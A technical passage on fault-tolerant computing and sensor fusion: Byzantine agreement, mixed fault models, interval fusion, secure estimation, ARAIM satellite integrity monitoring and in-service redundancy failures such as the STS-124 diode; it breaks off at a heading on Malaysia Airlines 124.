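A car can brake safely whether its computers use 40 metres or 41, but *The Byzantine Generals Problem* proves that approximate agreement is just as hard to reach as exact agreement. The proof assumes a procedure that guarantees that two loyal lieutenants will choose attack times within 10 minutes of each other, and of the general's time if he is loyal. The general could send 1:00 to mean "attack" and 2:00 to mean "retreat". A lieutenant whose procedure gives 1:10 or earlier attacks, and one whose procedure gives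 1:50 or later retreats. A lieutenant with a time in between asks the other and copies his decision, or retreats if the other is also undecided. Two loyal lieutenants can't start with opposite decisions, because their times are at most 10 minutes apart. The approximate procedure would therefore provide exact agreement, which is impossible with three participants.

The conclusion is correct and has a rigorous proof, but the paper advises readers to be very suspicious of informal reasoning like this because equally plausible "proofs" have been given for false results.

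### One relay round with four participants

With a third computer, C, the problem becomes solvable. S sends its reading to A, B and C, and each computer relays what it received to the other two, for a total of nine messages. Each computer then votes on the value it received directly and the two relayed to it.

The truck is 40 metres away. The table lists each computer's direct value first:

| Fault | Values at A | Values at B | Values at C | Outcome |
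|---|---|---|---|---|
| S sends 40 to A, 40 to B and 55 to C | 40, 40, 55 | 40, 40, 55 | 55, 40, 40 | All use 40 |
| S sends 40 to A, 55 to B and 70 to C | 40, 55, 70 | 55, 40, 70 | 70, 40, 55 | No majority, so all use the same fallback |
| C relays 55 to A and 70 to B | 40, 40, 55 | 40, 40, 70 | C is faulty | A and B use 40 |

If S is faulty, the three computers are healthy and correctly relay what they receive, so they all vote on the same three values. When S sends 55 only to C, C discards that value because the values from the other two computers outvote it. If C is faulty, A and B each still have two correct values, one from S and one from the other.

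When there is no majority, SIFT's clock procedure records a blank, which marks the source as faulty. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* also allows the median, which here is 55. The computers agree in either case. The fusion software can recognise a blank as a missing sensor, but the median creates a plausible-value fault, with every computer using the same wrong distance.

To tolerate two Byzantine faults, the system needs seven participants and a second relay round, in which computers pass on what other computers relayed to them. One reading then takes 156 messages instead of the nine needed for one fault. Each round also adds delay, which matters if the computers must agree before they can move a control surface or apply the brakes.

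Under the theorem, a participant is faulty if it malfunctions at any point in the exchange, so two brief faults can defeat four participants even if the faults never overlap. Suppose S's message to B is lost, and in the next round A's message to C is lost. Each lost message counts as a vote for "no reading". A has 40 from S, "no reading" from B and 40 from C. B has nothing from S but 40 from both A and C. Both use 40. C has 40 from S, nothing from A and "no reading" from B, so it concludes "no reading". Gascon and Tiwari (2014), in *A Synthesized Algorithm for Interactive Consistency*, showed that the algorithm of Pease and colleagues can fail when faults are transient, even if they are not malicious.

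### What signatures change

With three participants, A cannot verify what S sent to B unless S signs its readings. To sign a reading, S attaches a code that only S can generate and every computer can check. If S sends a signed 40 to A and a signed 55 to B, and the two computers exchange these messages, each has two different readings with valid signatures from S. This shows that S is faulty, and both computers use the same fallback.

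If B is faulty instead, it can't change the 40 it received to 55 without invalidating the signature. It can only pass on the 40 or withhold it, and A uses 40 in either case.

Signed messages allow agreement with any number f of faulty participants, although the exchange still takes f + 1 rounds. In his note, Lamport says that 2f + 1 processors are needed with signatures. This number is probably higher because the computers also vote on their outputs afterwards, which requires a healthy majority.

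Lamport adds that these signatures only have to withstand random failures, not an intelligent attacker, so they are much easier to implement than true digital signatures. He thinks most designers missed this point and used 3f + 1 processors because they believed signatures were too expensive. His advice would not suit a system where an attacker might control one of the computers.

A signature shows who sent a message and that nobody altered it on the way, but not that the message is true. A drifting lidar can sign an incorrect reading of 55 metres, and every computer will verify the signature and accept the reading. Detecting the error requires other sensors or a physical model, as with any fault that produces plausible values.

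Computers must still relay signed messages to each other. A marginal signal might arrive intact at A but with an invalid signature at B, and B will not have the valid copy unless A forwards it. Connecting every computer to the same wire does not solve this either, as the space shuttle's cracked diode showed.

### Mixing dead, wrong and inconsistent participants

The 3f + 1 rule treats every fault as the worst possible one, so a computer that has lost power counts as heavily as one that sends a different value to each of its neighbours. Five or six computers are therefore guaranteed to survive only one fault, the same as four. Adding a fifth or sixth computer lowers reliability, because there are more computers that can fail. Lincoln and Rushby note in *A Formally Verified Algorithm for Interactive Consistency Under a Hybrid Fault Model* (1993) that this seems counterintuitive, since six suitably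 organised computers can clearly survive more faults of some kinds than four.

Thambidurai and Park had proposed a finer classification in 1988. A participant with an asymmetric fault may send different values to different receivers, which makes it Byzantine in the strict sense. A participant with a symmetric fault sends the same wrong value to everyone, as a sensor with a plausible-value fault does. A benign fault produces a missing or obviously invalid message, which every healthy receiver recognises as faulty.

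With a asymmetric, s symmetric and b benign faults, and r relay rounds, the number of participants n must satisfy

n > 2a + 2s + b + r, with a ≤ r.

Counting votes explains most of the formula. Suppose the source is healthy and there is one relay round. A healthy computer votes on n − 1 values, including the one it received directly. It discards b of them as missing or invalid. At most a + s are wrong, so at least n − 1 − a − s − b are correct. The correct values are certain to win if

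n − 1 − a − s − b > a + s,

which is the same as n > 2a + 2s + b + 1. A benign fault adds one to the required number, because it only removes a vote. A symmetric fault adds two, because the system also needs a correct vote to cancel the wrong one. An asymmetric fault adds two and needs its own relay round. Each extra round adds another participant, because it runs among one participant fewer than the round before.

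The last column of the table shows how many participants the older rule would require if every fault counted as Byzantine:

| Faults present together | Relay rounds | Participants, mixed-fault formula | Participants, 3f + 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One asymmetric | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| One asymmetric, one benign | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| One asymmetric, one symmetric | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| One asymmetric, two benign | 1 | 6 | 10 |
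| Two asymmetric | 2 | 7 | 7 |

Protection against asymmetric faults can make symmetric faults more dangerous. Suppose S correctly sends 40 to A, B and C, but B and C both have symmetric faults and relay 55. Without relaying, A would use the 40 it received. With one relay round, A has 40, 55 and 55, and the majority vote selects 55. Lincoln and Rushby call the extra rounds "actively counterproductive" when all the faults are symmetric.

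The savings also depend on classifying each fault correctly. If a computer dies halfway through sending a message, some receivers have a valid value and others have nothing, so the fault is asymmetric. A designer who planned for one Byzantine computer and one dead one would have installed five participants, but tolerating one Byzantine computer and one that dies mid-message takes seven. A broken link also looks asymmetric, because only one receiver notices it. Lincoln and Rushby proved that a designer can instead count it as a symmetric fault in the receiving computer, so six participants are enough for a broken link and one Byzantine computer.

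### A flaw that took two faults to expose

Thambidurai and Park published an algorithm with their formula and a proof that the algorithm worked. Lincoln and Rushby discovered that the algorithm was incorrect while trying to verify it with PVS, a program for checking mathematical proofs.

The algorithm is a modified relay procedure. A computer that receives nothing, or something obviously invalid, records an error mark, E, and relays it. Before voting, each computer discards the Es so missing values cannot outvote real ones.

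Suppose S sends readings to four computers, A, B, C and D. S has gone silent, which is a benign fault, and D has an asymmetric fault. According to the formula, five participants are enough. A, B and C receive nothing from S, so they record E and relay it to the others. D reports a reading of 40 to A, 55 to B and 70 to C. Each healthy computer now has three Es and one number. It discards the Es, so D's number wins the vote, and A uses 40, B uses 55 and C uses 70.

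The algorithm would tolerate either fault alone. If only S is faulty, all the computers have only Es and agree that there is no reading. If only D is faulty, A, B and C each have three correct values and one wrong one. Testing each fault separately would therefore have missed the flaw. Adding computers would not have helped, because even with twenty healthy ones, each would discard twenty Es and adopt whatever number D sent it.

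The problem is that E has two meanings. A receiver records E when a relay sends nothing, and it should discard that E. But a healthy relay also sends E to report that the source was silent, and that E should count in the vote.

The obvious repair is to use a second mark, RE, for a reported error. A computer that receives nothing records E but sends RE to the others. But a faulty source can send E to A, RE to B and a number to C. A discards its own E and is left with a tie between one RE and one number. B and C each have two REs and one number, so both choose RE. Lincoln and Rushby tried further repairs that also failed, and wrote convincing but mistaken informal proofs for them.

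In the final algorithm, a computer that receives nothing from the source relays R(E), meaning "I report E", and also uses R(E) in its own vote. It discards only a plain E, which now always means that a relay itself was silent or sent something invalid. In the example, A, B and C each have three R(E)s and one number from D. R(E) is the majority, and removing the R leaves E, so all three agree that S sent nothing. With more relay rounds, the marks can be nested, so that R(R(E)) means a report of a report.

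Lincoln and Rushby verified this algorithm with PVS. The condition n > 2a + 2s + b + r remained valid, so the error was in the published procedure and its proof, not in the number of computers. Lincoln and Rushby note that the flaw was apparently absent from the version used in MAFT, the flight-control architecture for which engineers first developed mixed-fault models. Engineers at Allied-Signal, which developed MAFT, had also produced corrected versions.

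### Triplex, quadruplex and recovery

The three computers in a triplex system can mask any fault in one of them by voting on their outputs, provided that the healthy ones start with the same inputs. This depends partly on how the sensors are connected. If a sensor unit sends its readings directly to all three computers, it counts as a fourth participant, and the healthy computers can agree on an input after relaying what they received to each other once. If the sensor is connected to only one computer, which passes the readings to the other two, there are only three participants, and a fault in that computer can cause the others to disagree. The clocks on SIFT had the same problem, because each clock belonged to one processor.

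A quadruplex system can handle one inconsistent source, but only if the computers exchange their inputs. The space shuttle had four main computers, and the damaged unit that sent them data was a fifth participant. If nothing else was faulty, one round of relaying the received values to each other would have given the four computers a common value.

After losing a computer, a quadruplex system is no better protected than a triplex one. By the formula, a system needs five computers to tolerate one dead computer and one Byzantine one. An asymmetric architecture, in which not all participants are full computers, can reduce the hardware. *Formal Verification of an Interactive Consistency Algorithm for the Draper FTP Architecture* (Lincoln and Rushby, 1994) verifies a mixed-fault algorithm for one such design.

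There is little evidence of how widely manufacturers understood the problem. In his note, Lamport mentions a 1997 email from a former Boeing employee, who said that Boeing's airliner designers had known about the problem since 1986 and allowed for it. The employee also said that in the late 1980s and early 1990s, people at McDonnell-Douglas and those working on military aircraft and the space station at Boeing did not understand it.

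Even with enough computers, a system needs time to remove a faulty one before it can survive the next fault. SIFT identified the processor responsible for an error and gave its tasks to others. The designers did not try to protect the computer against a second failure during this reconfiguration, and their calculations assumed that such a failure would always be fatal. They estimated that each main processor would fail at a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour. If there are five processors and reconfiguration takes one second, a second failure occurs during it at a rate of

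5 × 10⁻⁴ × 4 × 10⁻⁴ × 1/3,600 ≈ 6 × 10⁻¹¹ per hour.

This is well below the target of 10⁻⁹, but a reconfiguration time of 18 seconds would use up the whole allowance. The calculation also assumes failures are independent. Wensley and colleagues justified this by pointing to physical barriers that stop a fault from spreading between units, but barriers don't protect identical processors from a shared design error.

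GeoShield, the method for railways and power grids described earlier, detects faults and recovers from them instead of masking them. To handle one fault, Cai and Phan require three computers in each region (2f + 1 for f faults) and run each task on two of them, so at least one copy is correct. The copies exchange signed results. If the results differ, a healthy copy sends evidence to the other computers, which repeat the calculation. They then exclude whichever computer produced the wrong result or raised a false alarm, and switch to a schedule prepared in advance for that set of failures.

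A system in which messages can take any length of time needs 3f + 1 computers to tolerate f faulty ones, even with signatures, but for a different reason from the 1980 theorem. A computer cannot wait for all n participants to answer, because f of them may never do so. It has to act on n − f replies, of which f may be faulty. The remaining n − 2f healthy replies outnumber the faulty ones only if n is greater than 3f.

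GeoShield avoids this requirement within a region by assuming a reliable network with a known maximum delay. Between regions, where the network is unreliable, a late message might come from a faulty computer or a poor connection. Two messages sent almost together normally arrive almost together, so Cai and Phan's method treats one that arrives much later than the other as suspicious. If a region receives no valid input for too long, it enters a safe mode. Cai and Phan state that the safety guarantee holds even when the assumption about delays is wrong.

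The acceptable delay depends on the machine. Cai and Phan give 2 seconds as a tolerable recovery time for one kind of emergency load shedding in a power grid. In that time, a car travelling at 25 metres per second covers 50 metres, more than the distance to a truck 40 metres ahead.

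## 1987–2026: estimating a quantity when several sensors may be wrong

Relaying messages can give every computer the same list of sensor readings, but some of those readings may still be wrong. To isolate that problem, suppose one computer that never fails reads n sensors, all measuring the distance to a truck. It doesn't need to agree with any other computer, so the 3f + 1 theorem doesn't apply. It only has to estimate the distance when some sensors are silent and others are wrong.

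### Counting silent and wrong sensors

If m sensors are silent and s are wrong, the computer receives n − m readings, of which n − m − s are correct. In the worst case, all the wrong sensors report the same wrong distance. The correct readings still form the larger group if n − m − s > s, which is the same as

n ≥ 2s + m + 1.

If at most s of 2s + 1 sensors are wrong and the rest agree, the computer can mask the faults by using the value that most sensors report. With only 2s sensors measuring the distance to a truck, s may report 40 metres and s may report 55. The computer could receive these same readings whether the truck was at 40 metres or 55, so no method can recover the distance from them alone.

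Detection takes fewer sensors, because one correct reading is enough to contradict the wrong ones:

n ≥ s + m + 1.

The masking condition is the mixed-fault formula for computers with the numbers of inconsistent participants and relay rounds set to zero. As in that formula, each silent sensor adds one to the number of sensors required, and each wrong sensor adds two.

Each cell below gives the largest number of wrong sensors that the computer can mask, followed by the largest number it can detect:

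| Silent sensors | Three sensors in total | Four in total | Five in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 / 2 | 1 / 3 | 2 / 4 |
| 1 | 0 / 1 | 1 / 2 | 1 / 3 |
| 2 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 1 / 2 |

A system with three sensors can mask one silent sensor or one wrong sensor, but masking both at once takes four sensors. Three-sensor and four-sensor systems both pass tests that inject each fault separately. Only a test that combines a silent sensor with a wrong one will distinguish the two systems.

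The count also explains why it matters whether the computer excludes a drifting lidar before the radar goes silent. If it does, the lidar counts as silent too, and three sensors are enough to tolerate two silent ones. If the lidar is still part of the vote, it counts as wrong, and the car needs a fourth sensor.

The rule assumes that the computer can tell when a sensor has gone silent. A frozen camera that keeps sending its last picture counts as wrong, not silent. The rule also assumes that correct sensors agree within a tolerance and that wrong ones fall outside it. If correct sensors can be off by 1 metre either way, two of them can differ by 2 metres. With the truck at 40 metres, a faulty sensor that reports 41.5 will match a correct reading of 41 but not a correct reading of 39, so the computer has no clear majority group to choose.

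Communications engineers use the same arithmetic to design error-correcting codes. An erasure is a symbol that the receiver knows is missing, and an error is a symbol that has changed without the receiver knowing. If any two valid messages differ in at least d positions, the receiver can correct s errors and m erasures together if d ≥ 2s + m + 1. Repeating one symbol n times gives d = n, so n sensors measuring the same distance are equivalent to a repetition code. A car's designer has less freedom than a code's designer in adding redundancy, because it has to come from what sensors can measure.

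### Fusing ranges of values

To allow for tolerances, each sensor can report a range that should contain the true value. Marzullo (1990), in *Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors*, showed how to combine these ranges when up to f of the n sensors may be wrong. The true value must lie in at least n − f of the ranges, so the computer finds the lowest and highest points that do and returns the interval between them.

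Suppose the truck is at 40 metres, and one of four sensors may be wrong:

| Sensor | Reported range, metres |
|---|---|
| Lidar | 38 to 41 |
| Radar | 39 to 46 |
| Camera | 39.5 to 44 |
| Second lidar (faulty) | 44.1 to 46.6 |

Only the points from 39.5 to 41 lie in three ranges, so that interval is the result. The second lidar's range doesn't overlap it, so the computer can identify that sensor as wrong.

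If the faulty range moves down by 20 centimetres, to between 43.9 and 46.4 metres, it overlaps the camera's range. The points from 43.9 to 44 now also lie in three ranges, so the result widens to between 39.5 and 44, and its upper limit rises by 3 metres. The two lidars contradict each other, so one of them must be wrong, but the computer can no longer identify which.

Rushby (2002), in *Formal Verification of Marzullo's Sensor Fusion Interval*, warns that such a jump could pass through the control system to the actuators and affect safety. He credits Lamport with noticing the problem in 1987 and describes a later solution by Schmid and Schossmaier. When one sensor may be wrong, their method takes the second-highest lower limit and the second-lowest upper limit. In the example, this gives 39.5 to 44 both before and after the shift, but that interval is 4.5 metres wide even when Marzullo's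 method would give one of 1.5 metres. Rushby used PVS to verify that both methods always include the true value if at most f sensors are wrong.

A result that includes the true value may still be too wide to be useful. Marzullo proved that if fewer than half of the sensors are faulty, the result is no wider than the range reported by at least one sensor, but that sensor may be faulty. Suppose a lidar correctly reports 38 to 40 metres and a radar correctly reports 40 to 42, while a faulty camera reports 38 to 42. Every point from 38 to 42 lies in at least two of the three ranges, so the result is 4 metres wide, twice as wide as either correct range.

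If fewer than a third of the sensors are faulty, the resulting range is no wider than the range of at least one correct sensor. Adding a fourth sensor that correctly reports 39 to 41 narrows the result to 39 to 41, because each point must now lie in three sensors' ranges.

Tolerating one faulty sensor takes four sensors if the range it reports may be wrongly wide, and three if the computer can recognise an excessive width. Two are enough if the sensors are fail-silent. Byzantine agreement also requires four participants to tolerate one fault, but for a different reason. Here there is only one computer, and the fourth sensor limits the width of the result.

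Marzullo also considered sensors that fail briefly and recover. The limit f must then cover every sensor that fails at any time while the computer collects one set of readings. If a camera gives a wrong value at the start of that period and a lidar gives one at the end, the computer has two wrong readings, even though only one sensor was faulty at any moment.

### From a range to a single estimate

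A controller usually needs one number instead of a range. In a sensor network, a faulty unit may also send different ranges to different computers, so the computers get different results. Brooks and Iyengar addressed both problems in *Robust distributed computing and sensing algorithm* (1996). *Functional Characterization of Fault-Tolerant Integration in Distributed Sensor Networks* (1991) had already built on Marzullo's method by proposing a way to narrow the result when there are many sensors.

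Ao, Wang and colleagues (2015), in *On Precision Bound of Distributed Fault-Tolerant Sensor Fusion Algorithms*, illustrate the Brooks–Iyengar algorithm with five units, one of them faulty. One computer has the ranges 2.7 to 6.7, 0 to 3.2, 1.5 to 4.5, 0.8 to 2.8 and, from the faulty unit, 1.4 to 4.6. It keeps the regions that lie in at least four ranges:

| Region | Ranges that contain it | Midpoint |
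|---|---|---|
| 1.5 to 2.7 | 4 | 2.1 |
| 2.7 to 2.8 | 5 | 2.75 |
| 2.8 to 3.2 | 4 | 3.0 |

The computer then averages the midpoints, weighting each by the number of ranges that contain its region. This gives (4 × 2.1 + 5 × 2.75 + 4 × 3.0) / 13, or about 2.63. It also reports the range from 1.5 to 3.2, as Marzullo's method would.

In an ordinary average, a single faulty unit can shift the result by any amount, and can shift it differently for each computer. The Brooks–Iyengar algorithm limits the disagreement. For N units, τ of them faulty, Ao and colleagues prove that the limit is 1 / (1 + α) times the one for Marzullo's method, where

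α = (N − τ) / ((2N − τ)τ).

With five units and one fault, the factor is 9/13, or about 0.69. With 100 units and a third of them faulty, it is about 0.99, so the improvement almost disappears. The computers still end up with slightly different estimates, which may be unacceptable if they have to make the same yes-or-no decision.

### Sensors that measure different things

Most vehicles don't carry five sensors for every quantity, but they can often check one quantity against another. For example, a car can predict its next distance to a truck from the last distance and the speed at which it is approaching. Marzullo used a similar check in his example of a computer-controlled train. The program estimated the train's position from its starting point and the commands sent to it, then compared the estimate with signals from sensors along the track.

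Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, calculated how many sensors can be wrong before a system's state can no longer be recovered. The state x(t) is a list of numbers that describes the system, such as distance and closing speed. It changes according to a known linear rule, x(t + 1) = Ax(t), and the sensors report y(t) = Cx(t) + e(t), where the matrix C specifies what each sensor measures and e(t) contains the errors. A wrong sensor's error can have any size and can change over time, but the set of wrong sensors stays the same.

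Their result depends on observability. A system is observable if its readings over time are enough to determine its state. If a lidar reads 40 metres and then 37.5 metres a tenth of a second later, those readings give both the distance and the closing speed of 25 metres per second. A Doppler sensor that measures only speed would give the same readings at any distance, so the system is not observable with that sensor alone.

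The computer can correct s wrong sensors if and only if the system remains observable after the removal of any 2s sensors. Otherwise, two different states could produce identical readings from the remaining sensors. If half of the removed sensors reported readings that fit one state and the other half reported readings that fit the other, the computer could not tell which half was wrong, as in the tie between 40 and 55 metres. When all the sensors measure the same distance, one remaining sensor is enough, so n ≥ 2s + 1. If another m sensors are silent, the system must remain observable after the removal of any 2s + m sensors.

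Whether a car can correct a wrong sensor therefore depends on what its sensors measure as well as how many it has. A car with two lidars and two Doppler sensors cannot always correct even one wrong sensor, because removing both lidars leaves the distance unobservable. If one lidar overstates the distance by 15 metres from the start, the car cannot tell which lidar is wrong, because the readings of both fit the truck's motion equally well. The Doppler sensors can help identify a lidar that drifts, because its readings imply the wrong closing speed. Replacing one Doppler sensor with a third lidar would let the car correct any one wrong sensor.

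Fawzi and colleagues also proved that "almost all" systems with p sensors reach the theoretical maximum, which is the largest whole number below p/2. Here "almost all" means that a system with randomly chosen matrices reaches the maximum with probability 1. Real matrices are not random. They contain zeros because, for example, a speed sensor doesn't respond to distance. Real systems can therefore fall short of the maximum, as the car with two lidars and two Doppler sensors does.

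In the worst case, an engineer checking a particular system has to test every subset of its sensors, which is about a million subsets for 20 sensors and a trillion for 40. During operation, the computer must similarly search for the smallest set of wrong sensors that would explain the readings. This problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. The search is manageable when few sensors are faulty, since 20 sensors form only 190 pairs.

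Fawzi and colleagues proposed a faster alternative that minimises the total size of the discrepancies instead of the number of wrong sensors. When all the sensors measure one quantity in the same units, this gives the median. In other cases it may correct fewer faults than a full search. Suppose two sensors correctly report 40 metres, while a third reports in feet and wrongly gives 180, or about 55 metres. If the estimate is 40 metres, the third sensor is off by about 49 feet, so the total is 49. If the estimate is 55 metres, the other two are each off by 15 metres, so the total is only 30, and the faster method gives 55. A full search gives 40, because that requires only one wrong sensor. Converting the units would fix this example, but balancing sensors that respond differently to several changing quantities may be harder.

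The basic theorem also ignores ordinary measurement noise, which *Secure State Estimation* (2015) takes into account.

### Satellite navigation and the second bad satellite

A satellite navigation receiver measures its distance to each satellite from the signal's travel time. The receiver's own clock is slightly wrong, so it must solve for four unknowns: three coordinates and the clock error. If the satellites are well spread across the sky, four are enough. With a fifth, the receiver can detect one wrong distance. With a sixth, it can identify the faulty satellite, because removing any two still leaves four.

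According to the *ARAIM milestone 2 report*, the aviation community has known this kind of check, called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM), since the late 1980s. In one common version, the receiver finds the position and clock error that best fit all the measured ranges. It then computes the residuals, which are the differences between the measured ranges and those implied by this solution, and raises an alarm if the sum of their squares is too large. Early RAIM assumed no more than one satellite would be faulty at a time.

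A simplified example on a straight road shows how two errors can pass this test. A receiver has two transmitters to the west and two to the east, and must find its position and clock error. If one western range is 20 metres too long, it conflicts with the other western range and the residuals are large. If both western ranges are 20 metres too long, the receiver can fit all four ranges with zero residuals. It places itself 10 metres too far east and adds 10 metres to its estimated clock error. Together, these changes lengthen the predicted western ranges by 20 metres and leave the eastern ones unchanged.

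The same can happen with five satellites when two of their ranges are wrong. The three correct ranges cannot determine four unknowns, so many false positions fit them, and the two wrong ranges may fit one of those positions too. If a sixth satellite with a correct range is added, the first five may still agree on a false position. A receiver that expects only one bad satellite would then exclude the sixth.

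Two independent errors would rarely match so well, but a shared cause can make them match. For instance, if a control centre sent every satellite wrong data about the Earth's rotation, the ranges would all fit the same displaced position.

Advanced RAIM uses satellites from several constellations, such as the US GPS and the European Galileo. The US researchers who first proposed it also started with single faults, but the ARAIM Technical Subgroup's *ARAIM TSG Reference ADD v3.1* records that it later became apparent that multiple simultaneous faults could not be ruled out. A ground system sends the receiver an "integrity support message" containing the probability of a fault in one satellite (P_sat), the probability of a fault in an entire constellation (P_const), and limits on ordinary range errors.

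*Advanced RAIM User Algorithm Description* (Blanch, Walter and colleagues, 2012) sets out a baseline procedure. The receiver lists the possible faults, including combinations, and calculates the probability of each. For each fault j, it calculates its position without the satellites involved and compares the result with the position from all satellites. If the two differ by more than a threshold Tⱼ, the receiver has detected a fault.

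If every difference is within its threshold, the receiver calculates a vertical protection level, VPL, a limit that its height error should almost never exceed. ICAO (2026), the United Nations aviation agency, presents the calculation in roughly this form:

Σ pⱼ × Q((VPL − Tⱼ) / σⱼ) = permitted risk.

Here pⱼ is the prior probability of fault j, and σⱼ is the uncertainty of the position calculated without the affected satellites. Q gives the probability that a normally distributed error exceeds a given number of standard deviations. If fault j has occurred undetected, the full solution is within Tⱼ of a solution that the fault cannot affect. The error can exceed VPL only if that unaffected solution is wrong by more than VPL − Tⱼ. The calculation doesn't depend on the size of the fault. *Fault Detection and Exclusion Using Solution Separation and Chi Squared RAIM* describes a slower method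 that searches for the most dangerous fault and can give a tighter bound on the risk.

In the road example, the receiver cannot calculate its position without both western transmitters. If that pair is on its list, it cannot give a protection level, so it reports that its position is unusable instead of giving a wrong one.

The prior probabilities determine which combinations the receiver has to check. Studies commonly use 10⁻⁵ for P_sat, 10⁻⁴ for P_const and a permitted risk of 10⁻⁷ per approach. With ten satellites in each of two constellations, these values give:

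| Fault | Cases | Total probability |
|---|---|---|
| One satellite | 20 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| One whole constellation | 2 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Two satellites | 190 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁸ |
| One satellite and the other constellation | 20 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Both constellations | 1 | 10⁻⁸ |

The probabilities in the last three rows add up to about 5 × 10⁻⁸, half of the permitted risk. The receiver can skip those combinations, subtract their probability from its allowance and check 22 faults instead of 233. If P_sat were 10⁻⁴, two-satellite faults alone would have a total probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁶, 20 times the permitted risk, and the receiver would have to check them too.

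*Reduced Subset Analysis for Multi-Constellation ARAIM* (Walter, Blanch and Enge, 2014) reduces this work by using positions that exclude an entire constellation. A position calculated without any Galileo satellites is unaffected by any of the 45 pairs of Galileo faults, or by any larger combination of them. However, it is less precise because it uses fewer satellites.

As with aircraft systems, the probabilities of fault combinations are calculated on the assumption that the faults are independent. P_const accounts for causes shared within a constellation, much as the beta factor does for redundant sensors, but the receiver has to rely on the published value. The probabilities also depend on how a fault is defined. Inside GNSS's *What commitments have the various constellation providers made to GNSS users* explains that, for every constellation except Galileo, an excessive range error counts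 as a fault only if it lasts longer than 10 seconds.

Alonso Alonso's *Galileo broadcast ephemeris and clock errors and observed fault probabilities for ARAIM* reports two satellite faults between August 2017 and July 2022, one lasting 30 minutes and the other 10. Together, they took up less than a millionth of the total satellite time for a constellation of more than 20 satellites, well below the usual assumption of 10⁻⁵. Two events are too few for a precise estimate, and they provide little evidence about how often an entire constellation fails.

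Advanced RAIM was still being developed in the mid-2020s. The FAA's *ARAIM Performance Analysis (PAN) Report #13* (2023) described the standards as evolving, with performance requirements to follow. The original RAIM supports only lateral navigation, but Advanced RAIM may also support vertical guidance, where an undetected error is more serious. Lopez Cepero (2025) reports that the plans extend only to LPV-200, a type of approach in which the pilot must decide at a height of 200 feet whether to land.

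For that approach, the vertical protection level must not exceed 35 metres. *High-Availability Integrity Monitoring for Multi-Constellation GNSS Navigation with Non-Gaussian Errors* (2025) found that the baseline method gave levels above 60 metres with GPS and Galileo together. Galileo's range errors included more large values than a normal distribution predicts, so the method had to use very cautious error bounds. A receiver with protection levels that high could not be used for the approach, even if its actual error were only a few metres. A modified method kept the level below 40 metres and met the 35-metre limit more than 92% of the time.

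### Sensors that falsify data together

The 2s + m + 1 rule assumes that all the wrong sensors agree. If they don't, the computer may tolerate more faults than the rule guarantees. Suppose five sensors report 40, 40, 12, 55 and 70 metres. Three of them are wrong, one more than the rule allows, but the two correct readings are the only ones that match, so a vote would still choose 40. If the three wrong sensors all reported 55, a vote would choose 55. An attacker, or a shared cause such as ice, could produce this agreement.

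Weak fusion methods can fail with far fewer wrong sensors. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* considers 20 sensors that average their measurements to decide which of two conditions is true. Suppose the readings centre on −2.5 in the first condition and +2.5 in the second. If the first condition is true and two sensors each add 27 to their readings, the average rises from −2.5 to 0.2, and the network chooses the wrong condition. The median of the 20 readings would barely change.

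The thesis also analyses a contest in which the attacker chooses how much to add and the defender chooses which extreme readings to discard. At equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone. With 20 sensors, the equilibrium payoff rose from about 0.02 to 0.11 when the share of corrupted sensors rose from 10% to 20%, so the attacker gained from controlling more sensors even against the defender's best limit for discarding readings.

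Fang, Blum and colleagues (2025), in *Cyber Security of Sensor Systems for State Sequence Estimation*, consider a stronger attacker, who can control any number of sensors and change which ones at every step. An attacker can falsify a radar reading by recording the radar's pulse and playing it back late. A delay of 100 nanoseconds would make a truck at 40 metres appear to be at 55. Fang and colleagues point out that defences relying on an honest majority can perform very poorly if most sensors are under attack.

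Anomaly detectors instead learn from normal data which sequences of readings are possible, so they do not need a majority of sensors to be correct. But if an attacker replaces a stopped truck's readings with those of a truck braking normally, the detector accepts the false sequence because the values and the way they change are all plausible.

Fang and colleagues therefore add a second check. A machine-learning model predicts each new reading from earlier accepted data, and the system compares the actual readings with this prediction. When the attacker did not know about the defence, the estimates were almost as good as those of a method given the identities of the attacked sensors. When the attacker did know, extra checks reduced the worst-case error but made estimates slightly worse when there was no attack.

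This is consistent with the 2s + m + 1 rule, because the rule considers only one set of readings, while the prediction adds evidence from the past, much like the estimated position in Marzullo's train example. The prediction is useful only if the earlier data were sound. If most of a car's distance sensors are already wrong in the same way when it starts, the car has no reliable history to compare them with.

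## 2003–2026: failures in service that defeated redundant sensors

A system with three sensors can mask one wrong reading if the other two are correct and the software excludes the wrong one. Investigators have found aircraft on which one of these conditions was not met. On some, two sensors froze in nearly the same position, so the software rejected the third, which was correct. On others, enough sensors were working, but the software still passed wrong values to the flight controls.

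### Byzantine faults in real equipment

Driscoll, Hall and colleagues (2003), in *Byzantine Fault Tolerance, from Theory to Reality*, described Byzantine faults that had occurred in real equipment, and Driscoll and colleagues did so again a year later. They thought that people who design, build and maintain highly dependable systems still did not understand the problem well enough. RVS, a research group at Bielefeld University, summarises one of their examples, in which a series of incidents affected the digital control system of a major airliner type and almost led to the type's grounding. The summary does not name the aircraft, so the example is hard to check.

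In NASA's *Test Stories*, Driscoll later gave a fuller account of the space shuttle's cracked diode. On 13 May 2008, during fuel loading for mission STS-124, one of the four main computers split from the others. A second followed three seconds later, and the last two split during troubleshooting.

The shuttle's software had a procedure for input errors that only some computers detected. However, a three-to-one split looks the same whether the computer that disagrees is faulty or has received a damaged signal. In the second case, a majority vote would exclude a healthy computer, then perhaps another, and leave the damaged unit in service. NASA attributes the failure to a design mistake in the error-handling procedure.

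The headline of NASASpaceflight's *STS-124* (2008) confirms that technicians removed the faulty unit, although replacing a unit does not correct a procedure. Driscoll writes that the disagreement stopped the launch countdown, but this is doubtful because NASASpaceflight reported days later that managers had yet to set a launch date. The fault more likely interrupted preparations on the launch pad.

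The heavy-ion tests of the TTP/C data bus, described earlier, also showed how a recovery procedure can fail. When a fault splits the chips into two groups, those in the smaller group are supposed to stop transmitting, which restores the network if the fault was brief. In several runs, the damaged chip kept transmitting and dividing the others until the whole system failed. Later chips have parity checks to detect corrupted memory, and a central guardian can reduce the risk from badly timed messages.

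### Malaysia Airlines 124: a failed sensor returns to use

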